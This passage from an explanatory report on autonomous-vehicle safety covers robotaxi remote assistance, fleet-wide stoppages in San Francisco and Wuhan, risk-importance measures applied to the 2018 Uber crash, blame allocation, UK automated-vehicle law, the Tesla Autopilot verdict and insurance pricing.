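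Ishida and Yamamoto note a common belief that driverless trains are more reliable because they eliminate human error. Testing this belief would require comparing injuries per passenger journey on driverless and driver-operated lines. The lines would need similar equipment because platform gates, which every Seaside Line station has, help keep people off the track whether or not the train has a driver.

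## Remote assistance and failures that stop many vehicles at once

The Yokohama dispatchers could stop a train from their control room, but they had no alarm to alert them that one was running backwards. Robotaxi companies also have control rooms, where staff mostly provide remote assistance, which means answering queries from a vehicle or suggesting a path without driving it continuously. How much of a driver's protection this replaces depends on what the staff can do and how many other vehicles need them at once.

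### From answering a question to driving

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. One was Aurora, which runs driverless lorries. Its staff can only offer information or advice, as Interiano (2026) explained in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, and a lorry acts on it only if it can do so safely. Replies from the other companies describe several kinds of help:

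| Kind of help | Example | What controls the car |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | A Waymo agent checks whether anyone is still in the car | The automation |
| Approving or suggesting a path | A Motional agent suggests two lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area | The automation, which can refuse |
| Moving a stopped car a short way | A Waymo agent prompts a car to creep onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph | The automation, at a fixed steering angle |
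| Driving remotely | A Tesla operator takes over a car that is stationary or barely moving and drives it at up to 10 mph | The operator |

Tesla describes direct control as a last resort. Waymo says nobody has used its hard-shoulder tool outside training.

A driver is expected to notice when the automation fails, but remote staff generally are not. Waymo's agents wait in a pool rather than watching particular cars. They take a request from whichever car sends one and return to the pool, usually within seconds. If a radar stops detecting objects and the software does not detect the fault, the car sends no request, so remote staff do not catch this kind of failure. They are also too slow to help with sudden failures, and Waymo says it did not design the requests for avoiding collisions. Remote assistance mainly helps a car that has detected a problem and can safely wait.

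Remote staff can also introduce mistakes. All seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. A car can use its own sensors to check a suggested path for obstacles, but it is less able to check an agent's answer to a question, because it sends questions when its own assessment is uncertain.

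### Delay, lost connections and vehicles per person

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way signal delay between car and control room of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad, which are in the Philippines. According to Markey's office, Nuro reported 200 milliseconds, and Motional reported 300 from car to agent and 80 from agent to car. May Mobility's usual delay was 100 to 140 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

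Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 30 mph travels four metres in that time, and one at Tesla's 10 mph limit travels 1.3 metres. No research or federal standard has set an equivalent limit for remote assistance. Milliseconds matter less in remote assistance because the car keeps checking its surroundings while it waits and can reject advice that no longer fits. Most of the wait comes from finding a free agent, who then has to understand the scene and reply. Waymo says the total wait averages "a matter of seconds", but that average doesn't show how long cars wait when many request help at once.

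The companies say their vehicles can reach safety on their own if the connection fails completely. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find an appropriate place to pull over, and Aurora's lorries can leave the motorway. Markey's office argues that a vehicle designed to stop when it loses contact with remote assistants must depend on them. The companies reply that the automation does all the driving. Both can be right, because a car may be able to avoid collisions without help but still need it to finish its trip or get out of other people's way.

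In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The fleet drove over four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an agent was on duty. These ratios are rough, because some cars are parked or charging and some agents deal with collisions and the police. They are also out of date, because Waymo served six cities then but 13 metropolitan areas by 1 September, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026).

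How close the system is to overload depends on both the number of staff and how often cars request help. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars do so. Waymo says requests per mile have fallen, and that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent answers. Motional says unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This suggests that its cars have got better at passing obstacles, but they may not need less help overall, because that share can fall while total interactions rise.

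Axios reported in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) that Markey has asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate. His office also announced a bill that would set standards for remote staff's location and qualifications, limit delay, and require companies to report more.

### Why one cause can stop a whole fleet

A company's robotaxis usually rely on the same software, maps, networks and staff, so a problem with any of these can affect passengers in different parts of a city at once. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several parts, safeguards or vehicles together, as the broken wire did in Yokohama.

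Suppose each of n cars has a chance p of stopping in a given hour for reasons of its own, and there is a chance q that a shared cause stops them all. Then:

chance that all n cars stop in the same hour = q + (1 − q) × pⁿ

If p, the chance that a car stops on its own in a given hour, is one in 1,000 (an invented figure), the chance that two cars both stop in the same hour by coincidence is one in a million. For 100 cars, it is 10⁻³⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. But if q, the hourly chance of a shared failure that stops every car, is one in 10,000, all 100 stop together about once every 14 months. Making each car more reliable reduces p but not q.

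The shared cause raises any one passenger's chance of a stop in a given hour by only about a tenth, from 0.1% to 0.11%. A passenger whose car stops alone can expect an agent to answer and a recovery crew to come, but when 100 cars stop together, their passengers compete for the same help, and the cars may block the crews' way. This raises h, the exposure formula's term for the chance that a failure injures somebody, and a count of stops per million miles would not show the increase.

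Human drivers share some causes of failure, such as fog or ice, but they do not depend on the same server or wait in the same queue for advice. When a small remote team replaces 1,000 drivers, all 1,000 cars therefore rely on one shared fallback instead of 1,000 largely separate ones.

### An invented queue

Suppose each of 1,000 vehicles requests 30 seconds of help once an hour. One person can answer 120 such requests an hour, so 15 staff can answer 1,800. They receive only 1,000, so they are free 44% of the time and few cars wait long.

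Then a blackout makes requests ten times as frequent. Over the next hour the staff receive 10,000 requests and answer 1,800, leaving 8,200 waiting. At that rate, the last of these will wait over four and a half hours. Even if the power returned at the end of that first hour and requests fell back to the normal 1,000 an hour, the backlog would shrink by only 800 an hour and take more than ten hours to clear.

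This calculation assumes that cars keep driving and sending new requests while earlier ones wait. If each car instead stops until somebody answers, no more than 1,000 requests can be waiting. The queue then settles at about 820 cars stopped and 180 moving, because 180 cars sending ten requests an hour each make 1,800, the most the staff can answer. Each stop lasts about 27 minutes. The wait is much shorter than in the first version only because about four-fifths of the fleet is stopped and sending no new requests.

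The company would need 84 staff to keep up with 10,000 requests an hour. The original 15 could cope if the cars resolved nine in ten questions themselves before a staff member answered. Zoox can instead take robotaxis out of service when its staff are too busy. Waymo can pass work between its four centres, which helps if one fails but adds no capacity when all are full.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

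On the evening of 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, where Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis. Many stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing. Experts cited in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection to remote staff.

Waymo gave a different explanation three days later. Its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge of these requests created a backlog, and that slow responses added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

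A Waymo product director told city supervisors in March that the cars had coped early in the blackout, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The requests built up as the blackout continued into the evening. The invented queue would produce the same pattern, but Waymo has not published the request numbers needed for a proper comparison.

Frances Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Dividing that number by the 7,000 successful crossings would not give a failure rate, because some cars may have stopped elsewhere or more than once. But the stoppages show that the count of successful crossings is an incomplete measure of how the cars performed.

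The overload also slowed a second safeguard, Waymo's hotline for police, fire crews and other emergency services, when the cars needed people to move them. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, KQED reported in *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times in all, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo attributed both the slow remote assistance and the slow hotline to the same surge of requests, according to the county transportation authority's (SFCTA) summary of the March hearing.

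It is harder to establish how much danger this caused. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". At the city hearing, a supervisor showed video of fire engines and buses stuck behind stalled cars. Fortune (2025) reported Waymo's statement that most passengers had finished their trips before the cars pulled over or returned to depots. The extra exposure may therefore have fallen mostly on people outside the cars, including anyone waiting for an ambulance.

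Koopman told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems a fair description of the backlog, but the software decided when to request confirmation, so the cars' design and the staffing both contributed. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause worse delays than a staff shortage alone. He also noticed robotaxis blocking each other. Agents who treat each car separately may answer the one at the back first, though it cannot move until the one in front does.

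### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, failed more abruptly. Police said that several of its cars in Wuhan began stopping on main roads and elevated expressways at 8:57 p.m., according to TechNode (2026). They suspected a system malfunction. GDN Online reported that, according to the police, passengers had got out safely and nobody was hurt.

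Reuters (2026) attributes the best-known figure, at least 100 cars, to a traffic police officer in a video published by the news outlet The Paper, not to that statement. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city, according to Caixin Global (2026), so roughly a tenth of them stopped.

The cause of the Wuhan stoppage remains unconfirmed. A July article on the Chinese news site ifeng, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), reports that 80 to 100 cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. A customer service agent told one passenger that there was a network fault, which fits this account. But by early September Apollo Go had not published the cause or details of its repairs, according to *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (FintecDaily, 2026).

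Passengers' experiences varied widely. The one who heard about the network fault saw a message on the car's screen asking him to stay inside with his seat belt on, because staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes he pressed the emergency button. Somebody answered within seconds and told him he could leave, and the door opened normally. *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (ifeng, 2026) reports that another passenger said the system repeatedly cut off his emergency calls and that he phoned customer service more than 20 times before getting through. The July article describes someone stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours until traffic police came.

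These accounts are compatible if the emergency line worked but was overloaded, though no official finding confirms that. The traffic officer said that the doors could open but that some passengers hesitated to step out into heavy traffic. This doesn't contradict the other accounts, because traffic can trap passengers even when the doors are unlocked.

Reports of collisions are also unofficial, but they come from several outlets. Caixin Global mentions minor collisions. Wang Zhen's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* describes online videos of cars hit from behind, and the July article also reports several rear-end collisions. Some collisions therefore probably happened. The police statement does not rule them out, since people often escape minor collisions unhurt.

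In San Francisco, an outside event made many cars need help from the same staff, and the delays grew over hours. In Wuhan, if the reported cause is right, the cars lost a shared service and stopped at almost the same time. More remote staff would have helped in San Francisco, but they could have done little in Wuhan if the cars had lost the connection through which staff send advice.

A person in each driver's seat would probably have prevented most of the trouble in both places. A dark traffic light or a stationary car is easy to notice and leaves plenty of time to respond, and driving to the kerb takes only ordinary skill.

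### What the companies and regulators changed

After the blackout, Waymo began updating its whole fleet with information about regional power cuts so that cars would cross dark junctions more decisively. Because the cars share software, one update can correct all of them, whereas no city could retrain all its drivers in a week. Waymo also promised better emergency planning and apologised at the March hearing. The company and the city agreed that Waymo relied too much on emergency crews to move its cars.

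California's two robotaxi regulators said they were looking into the incident. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, called for additional permits once a fleet passes a certain size. Their proposal follows from the queue calculation, since a rule that works for 50 cars may fail for 1,000 even if each car performs as well as before.

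Over the 4 July weekend in 2026, dozens of Waymo cars stalled again in San Francisco, this time in gridlock after a fireworks show. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that several ran out of charge and crews had to tow them away. Information about power cuts could not have helped the cars with flat batteries. But both jams began with an event that affected many cars in one area, so a company that fixes only the cause of the last jam may still be unprepared for the next one.

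Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan the day after the stoppage. The Chinese government then stopped issuing new licences for level 4 vehicles and told local authorities to tighten safety reviews, as reported in Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The licence freeze also held back Baidu's competitors, whose cars had not stopped. Authorisations resumed in July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (2026), and a new national standard is to require cars to cope with lost connections by themselves.

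Apollo Go returned to three Wuhan districts in early August, mostly on simpler, quieter roads outside the centre, which reduces exposure to failure. FintecDaily reports that Apollo Go's updated user terms list network failures, hacking and power cuts among the known risks that passengers accept when they order a car. The terms inform passengers of these risks without reducing them, and passengers cannot judge how likely another stoppage is because no cause has been published.

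### When a stopped car is safe

Stopping protects passengers if they are less likely to be hurt in a stationary car than in a moving one. A car that can no longer detect what is ahead should usually brake at once, but one that has lost only its link to the cloud may still have working sensors, steering and brakes, and could use them to reach the roadside. If the reported cause in Wuhan is right, cars there stopped in a fast lane even though they could still have pulled over.

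The danger also depends on how fast the traffic behind is moving. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 18 metres to stop from 30 km/h, but almost 70 metres from 80 km/h. Most drivers would see a stationary robotaxi in time on a residential street, but some would not on an elevated expressway at night, even if its hazard lights were flashing. As with the unmanned German roadworks vehicle, avoiding a crash then depends on other drivers.

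The longer a car is stopped in a live lane, the more likely it is to be hit. If, for illustration, one in 100,000 approaching drivers fails to avoid the car and 1,000 vehicles an hour approach in that lane, the risk of a collision is about one in 3,000 for a two-minute stop and about one in 50 for a two-hour stop. A brief stop to get advice can therefore be reasonable even where a long wait for a recovery crew would not be. Passengers stopped on an expressway may have no good choice, because they could be hit from behind if they stay in the car or struck by traffic if they get out.

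A stop in a live lane can still count as a minimal risk condition, so Smith has argued for a minimum standard. He says a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for remote assistance, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3 instead of level 4. On that view, a company that removes the driver but still needs a person to clear the lane has not fully replaced the human fallback.

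A stop that is safe for one car may be unsafe when 100 cars do it at once. Other drivers can go around one robotaxi waiting at a dark junction, but several can block the junction and trap each other and a fire engine behind them. A company that tests its stopping rule on one car at a time will not find this problem.

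## How the risk is divided among contributors

When a robotaxi stalls at a dark junction and delays a fire engine, the car's software, the remote staff and the company that set staffing levels may all have contributed. A contributor is any component, person or organisation whose failure or decision adds to the risk. Engineers use importance measures to compare contributors. These measures show how the total risk would change if one contributor became more or less reliable.

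### Three importance measures

Birnbaum importance measures how much the risk changes with a part's reliability:

Birnbaum importance = risk if the part always fails − risk if it never fails

Fussell–Vesely importance is the share of the risk that involves a failure of the part:

Fussell–Vesely importance = (risk now − risk if the part never fails) ÷ risk now

Risk achievement worth is how many times larger the risk becomes without a safeguard:

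risk achievement worth = risk without the safeguard ÷ risk now

In the invented example, ignoring the driver's own mistakes, the driver's risk achievement worth is 100, because injuries would rise from 0.1 to 10 per million miles without the driver, as calculated earlier. A high value means the car depends heavily on its driver, not that the driver is doing badly.

There would be 10 injuries per million miles if the driver missed every failure and none if they caught every failure. The driver's Birnbaum importance is the difference between these rates, 10. Each extra percentage point of failures missed therefore adds 0.1 injuries per million miles, enough to double the present risk.

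Of that 10, 8 comes from visible failures and 2 from silent ones, so a one-point improvement in catching visible failures would prevent four times as many injuries as a one-point improvement in catching silent ones. But the driver already catches 99.9% of visible failures, and catching the remaining 0.1% would prevent only 0.008 injuries. Catching the remaining 4.6% of silent failures would prevent 0.092. The Fussell–Vesely shares, 8% for visible failures and 92% for silent ones, reflect how many injuries could still be prevented.

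With a driver, preventing one silent failure avoids 46 times as many injuries as preventing one visible failure, because the driver would probably have caught the visible one anyway. Without a driver, preventing either kind avoids the same number of injuries.

### Why shares can add to more than 100%

The driver's Fussell–Vesely share is 100%, because a perfect driver would have prevented all of these injuries. Adding the 8% for visible failures and the 92% for silent ones gives a total of 200%. The total exceeds 100% because each injury required both an automation failure and a driver who missed it, so it counts once towards each. An injury that required four things to go wrong would count four times.

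Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, always add up to the total risk. To calculate them, an analyst first assumes that no contributor ever fails, then introduces the real failure rates one contributor at a time and assigns each contributor the risk this adds. The added risk depends on the order, so the analyst repeats the calculation for every possible order and averages each contributor's results.

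If silent failures are added first, the risk stays at zero because a perfect driver catches them all. Making the driver fallible then adds 0.092 injuries, all of which are attributed to the driver. If the driver becomes fallible first, all 0.092 are attributed to the silent failures instead. Averaging the two orders assigns 0.046 to each. The 0.008 injuries from visible failures are divided in the same way.

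| Contributor | Fussell–Vesely share with a driver | Shapley share with a driver | Either share without a driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible failures | 8% | 4% | 80% |
| Silent failures | 92% | 46% | 20% |
| Driver missing a failure | 100% | 50% | None |
| Total | 200% | 100% | 100% |

Shapley shares look more precise than they are, because they depend on how the analyst lists the contributors. Suppose each injury also required the automatic emergency brake to fail, and the analyst listed the brake separately. The driver's share would then fall from a half to a third, equal to the shares of the automation and the brake, although nothing about the driver or the car had changed.

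The shares also depend on the standard of comparison. The table compares the driver with a perfect one, and by that standard the driver contributes to 0.1 injuries per million miles. A driver who caught 85% of failures would let through 1.5 injuries over the same distance, so compared with that driver, this one prevents 1.4.

No importance measure can rank a contributor that the analyst left out. In Yokohama, nobody had worked out what the motors would do if a power command arrived while both direction wires were dead, so a ranking of the train's known faults would not have included that case. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. They also criticise organisations that multiply small failure probabilities, often using manufacturers' own figures, and then ignore the tiny result. Their criticism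 is a good reason not to treat the shares as a complete account of the risk, but engineers can still use the shares to decide which known problem to fix first.

Company decisions are easy to leave out of a list of contributors because they are not component failures. Suppose the company in the invented example saves money by not monitoring its drivers' attention, and the catch rate for silent failures falls from 95.4% to 90%. Injuries rise from 0.1 to 0.208 per million miles, so the decision accounts for just over half the new total. Yet every accident report would describe a driver who missed a failure, without needing to mention the decision.

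### The Uber crash of 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's driving software, with one safety driver on board. In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae (2022) used 48 public reports to analyse how the crash happened.

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other". Each time, it lost the history of her movement that it needed to predict her path. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting, to avoid braking hard for false alarms, and it did not alert the safety driver during that second. Even after the wait it did not brake fully, because Uber relied on the safety driver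 to deal with imminent crashes.

The safety driver had looked down for about a third of the trip, and records indicate her phone was streaming a television show. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

| Contributor | What went wrong | What might have prevented the death |
|---|---|---|
| Software | It lost track of Herzberg's path and delayed its response | Continuous tracking, or immediate braking |
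| Safety driver | She was not watching the road | Seeing Herzberg and braking |
| Uber | It cut the crew from two to one, did not monitor drivers' attention, and disabled Volvo's emergency braking while its own software was driving | A second person, an attention monitor or a working emergency brake |
| Regulators | Arizona did not monitor the tests' safety, and the federal government relied on voluntary self-assessment | Possibly, a requirement to show that the tests were safe |

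Police calculated that Herzberg would have been clear of the car if she had walked another 2.1 feet (64 cm), which takes about half a second. The car was travelling at 39 mph. If it had braked hard as soon as it recognised the emergency, and the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to work, it would have reached her about 0.4 seconds later than it did, at roughly 17 mph. She might just have got clear, and would have been much more likely to survive if the car had still hit her. Even after all the earlier mistakes, braking without the one-second wait might therefore have saved her life.

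If the death required all four contributors to fail, each has a Fussell–Vesely share of 100% and a Shapley share of 25%. The regulators' part is the least certain, because Uber might have met stricter requirements and still had the crash. Blame also depends on what each contributor knew, what its duties were and how easily it could have acted differently, so even exact causal shares would not settle who was to blame.

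The safety driver bears some of the blame, because her main job was to watch the road. But she had only seconds to prevent the crash, while Uber had five months after cutting its crews to one person to notice that nobody was checking whether that person was paying attention. Uber also had no safety management system, and its staff could not halt testing when they had a safety concern.

### The moral crumple zone

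Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the person closest to it can absorb the blame, even if they had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone similarly absorbs the force of a crash, but it protects the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology.

The response to the Uber crash partly fits this description. Within days, Tempe's police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Two months later, US accident investigators published details of the software failures. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She had more control than the idea of a moral crumple zone implies, because she had a brake pedal and an attentive driver might well have used it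 in time. But she was the only one of the four contributors to receive a criminal penalty.

Elish also describes Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

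The certification rules for autopilots encouraged this view. As Elish explains, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Under that definition, a failed handover is always attributed to the pilot, even if pilots often get it wrong. A similar rule for level 3 cars would have the same effect. If the rule allowed drivers 7 seconds and many needed 9, the cars would comply and the drivers would appear to be at fault.

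People do not always blame the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that its technicians had no way of knowing it had malfunctioned. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. These differences suggest that operators are most likely to take the blame when they had some visible chance to act and the public hears about the accident before investigators finish. Elish's evidence comes from a few famous cases and mostly American news coverage, so it does not show how often this happens.

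Experiments support part of the argument. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), Awad, Levine and colleagues gave people short descriptions of crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human or a machine. When both the human and the machine made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than if it had been driving alone.

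| Who was driving when the car failed to avoid the pedestrian | Average blame rating for the car and its maker |
|---|---|
| The machine alone | 75.6 |
| The machine, with a human who should have intervened | 59.5 |
| A human, with a machine that should have intervened | 48.5 |

Adding a human supervisor therefore reduced the blame on the machine by about a fifth, although it made the same mistake. Awad and colleagues found no sign that this was because participants thought machines were less competent. They warned that juries might put too little pressure on the makers of partially automated cars. Real jurors hear weeks of evidence and see internal company documents, so they may judge differently from people who read a few sentences. The effect also disappeared when the cars had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

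If the effect holds in real cases, a company that removes the driver also loses someone who would have taken some of the blame. It would then have a stronger reason to prevent failures than a company that sells the same software for use with a human supervisor.

### Five sources of risk

Blaming the person closest to an accident can also leave the causes of the next one in place. Macrae used the Uber crash to develop a framework of five sources of risk, which he calls SOTEC after their initials.

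| Source | Where the risk comes from | A fact from the crash that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | The way parts of the system depend on each other | Each wrong classification disrupted path prediction, which delayed the response |
| Organisational | Management, staffing and oversight | Uber had no manager dedicated to the safety of its test operations |
| Technological | What the technology can and cannot do | The software was not designed to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crossing |
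| Epistemic | What people know and fail to find out | Uber had no routine way of knowing whether its safety drivers were watching |
| Cultural | Shared values, beliefs and habits | Drivers reportedly felt pressure to cover as many miles as possible |

Many facts fit more than one row. Uber's decision to use one person instead of two was organisational, but it also changed the system's structure by making the remaining driver the only safeguard against several kinds of software failure. A second person could have watched the computer while the driver watched the road, and might have objected to the driver streaming television.

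The structural row matters most when calculating exposure. Uber's software left imminent crashes to the safety driver but did not alert the driver until its one-second wait was over. An analyst who treated the software and the driver as independent safeguards and multiplied their failure rates would have underestimated the risk, because the same programming decision weakened both.

Macrae describes the framework as provisional because it is based on one crash and some of the press reports were contested. It also gives no weights, so it cannot show which source contributed most. It is better suited to finding contributors that a list of components would miss. An analyst can then add these to the calculation.

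### Recording who could have intervened

A large set of incidents might show whether crashes like Uber's, in which a person was nominally supervising, are typical. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and analysed 1,901 of them in detail. Their instructions for classifying incidents include a label for who stood between the system's act and the people it harmed. The options are the categories described earlier (human in, on or out of the loop), "human support", for a person who uses the system as a tool, and "unknown".

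An organisation is labelled "in the loop" only if a person reviews each case, so an automatic suspension of every account above some threshold is out of the loop. The person harmed never counts as the human in the loop. This makes sense for someone who receives a bad decision, but it is awkward for partially automated cars, where the driver is both supervisor and possible victim. A crash that killed a pedestrian would be labelled "on the loop", but the same failure might be labelled differently if it killed only the driver.

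Allmendinger and colleagues do not report how many incidents received each label, although the label is part of the dataset they released. They report instead whether companies had warned investors about the kind of harm that occurred. In half of the 1,901 incidents, the companies involved did not disclose that kind of risk before the incident or in their next regular filing.

Companies had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 58% of incidents where they only supplied the AI system, but in 24% of those where they only used it. They also tended to describe failures as risks to themselves. Companies had disclosed the type of risk at some point for 383 incidents involving AI safety and system failures, but for 245 of these, their filings listed only the company as a possible victim.

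Even complete totals for the label would not show how well human fallbacks work, because the databases, like the US crash reports described earlier, leave out most failures that a supervisor stopped in time. The databases also depend on news coverage, and the 1,901 incidents involve only companies that file with the US securities regulator, not private companies such as OpenAI. An AI model assigned the labels and agreed closely with a human coder in a check of 100 incidents, but the paper gives no separate agreement figure for the label about who could have intervened.

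### Britain's rules for a car without a driver

In an ordinary crash, an injured person usually claims against the driver who made the mistake, and that driver's insurer pays. When nobody is driving, the injured person might have to work out whether to claim against the carmaker, the software company, the fleet operator or the firm that maintained the sensors.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility in advance. Each authorised vehicle must have a company responsible for how it drives. If a person in the driver's seat can take over, prosecutors generally cannot charge them for the way the car drives itself, though they must respond when signalled to take control. On journeys with nobody in that role, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle.

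A separate 2018 law covers compensation. If an automated vehicle injures someone while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured person and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The injured person has to show that the vehicle caused the accident, but not which company made the mistake. The insurer, which has lawyers and engineers, takes on any dispute over how much each company owes.

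Most of this is not yet in use. Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) reported in June that the government had not listed any vehicle as automated under the 2018 law. The law firm CMS expects full implementation of the 2024 Act in the second half of 2027. The government still has to settle the safety principles for authorising vehicles. It published ten draft principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026) and took comments until 9 September.

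Regulations restricting how companies market automated vehicles will take effect sooner, on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. Misleading names are a safety problem as well as a legal one, because a driver who believes a level 2 car drives itself may stop supervising it while still being responsible for what it does.

### A jury divides the fault

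A US jury had to divide the fault for a 2019 crash in Florida involving partial automation. 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports that a Tesla on Autopilot went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph while its driver was bending down to pick up his phone. The Tesla hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, neither of whom had chosen to use Autopilot.

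In August 2025 the jury found the driver mostly to blame but also held Tesla responsible because of faulty technology (Fortune, 2025). Michigan Public (2025) reported that the jury set compensation for the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was one-third, or $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla therefore owed $243 million, about three-quarters of all the damages, although the jury had assigned it only a third of the fault.

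The jury's shares add up to 100%, as Shapley values do, but the jury bases them on a judgment about conduct. If either an attentive driver or a car that stopped at the junction would have prevented the crash, the driver and the car each have a Fussell–Vesely share of 100%.

The final amount is uncertain. Tesla says that a pretrial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce its total to $172 million. The plaintiff says the limit is based on the full $129 million in compensatory damages, so the $200 million punitive award would be well below it.

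Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the case as pending in its latest update, on 9 July. The Chamber and other business groups have urged the court to overturn the verdict, arguing that it would require manufacturers to adopt features that are not standard. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least reduce the punitive damages. Tesla argues that the verdict would discourage innovation and harm road safety. It could plausibly improve safety instead, because a company that has to pay when inattentive drivers crash has a reason to monitor them better.

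If there had been no driver, nobody in the car could have taken the other two-thirds of the fault. Suppose an injury costs $500,000 and a partially automated car causes 0.1 injuries per million miles. If its maker pays a third of the cost, it can expect to pay about $17,000 per million miles. If the maker of an equally safe driverless car pays the full cost, it can expect to pay $50,000. Removing the driver would therefore triple the company's bill even if the injury rate stayed the same. To avoid that increase, the company would have to reduce injuries by two-thirds.

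### Setting a price with few claims

Insurers have to estimate that bill before they can sell a policy. They normally rely on large numbers of past claims from drivers whose behaviour changes slowly. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, explains that this method does not suit robotaxis because claims are rare, companies keep moving into new cities, and each software release can suddenly change the risk.

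Jang cites earlier research that found only two bodily injury claims against Waymo in 25.3 million driverless miles. With so few claims, the true rate is very uncertain. A count of two is statistically compatible with a long-run average of about 0.2 to 7 claims over the same distance.

Actuaries deal with small numbers by combining a group's own record with a wider average. In the classic version of the method:

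estimated rate = Z × the group's own rate + (1 − Z) × the wider average

Z is the credibility weight, which rises towards 1 as the group gains experience. Jang applied a more elaborate version of the formula to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four US metropolitan areas. The weights for whole cities were between 0.12 and 0.46, so a city's own record always counted for less than half of the estimate. Suppose a city has 2 crashes per million miles and the wider average is 4. A weight of 0.12 gives an estimate of 3.76, and a weight of 0.46 gives 3.08.

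For a city with no robotaxis yet, Jang's model gives more weight to data from cities with similar roads, pedestrian numbers and past crashes. This makes sense because a record from the wide streets of Phoenix may be of little use for predicting risk in Boston. But four cities are too few to show that measuring similarity in this way improves the estimates. Jang calculates that it would take about twelve to detect an improvement.

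The model estimates how often crashes happen, not who should pay for them. Its 648 crashes come from reports to the federal safety regulator, not from insurance claims, so many may never lead to a payment. An insurer still has to estimate what share of the crashes will lead to claims and how much each claim will cost.

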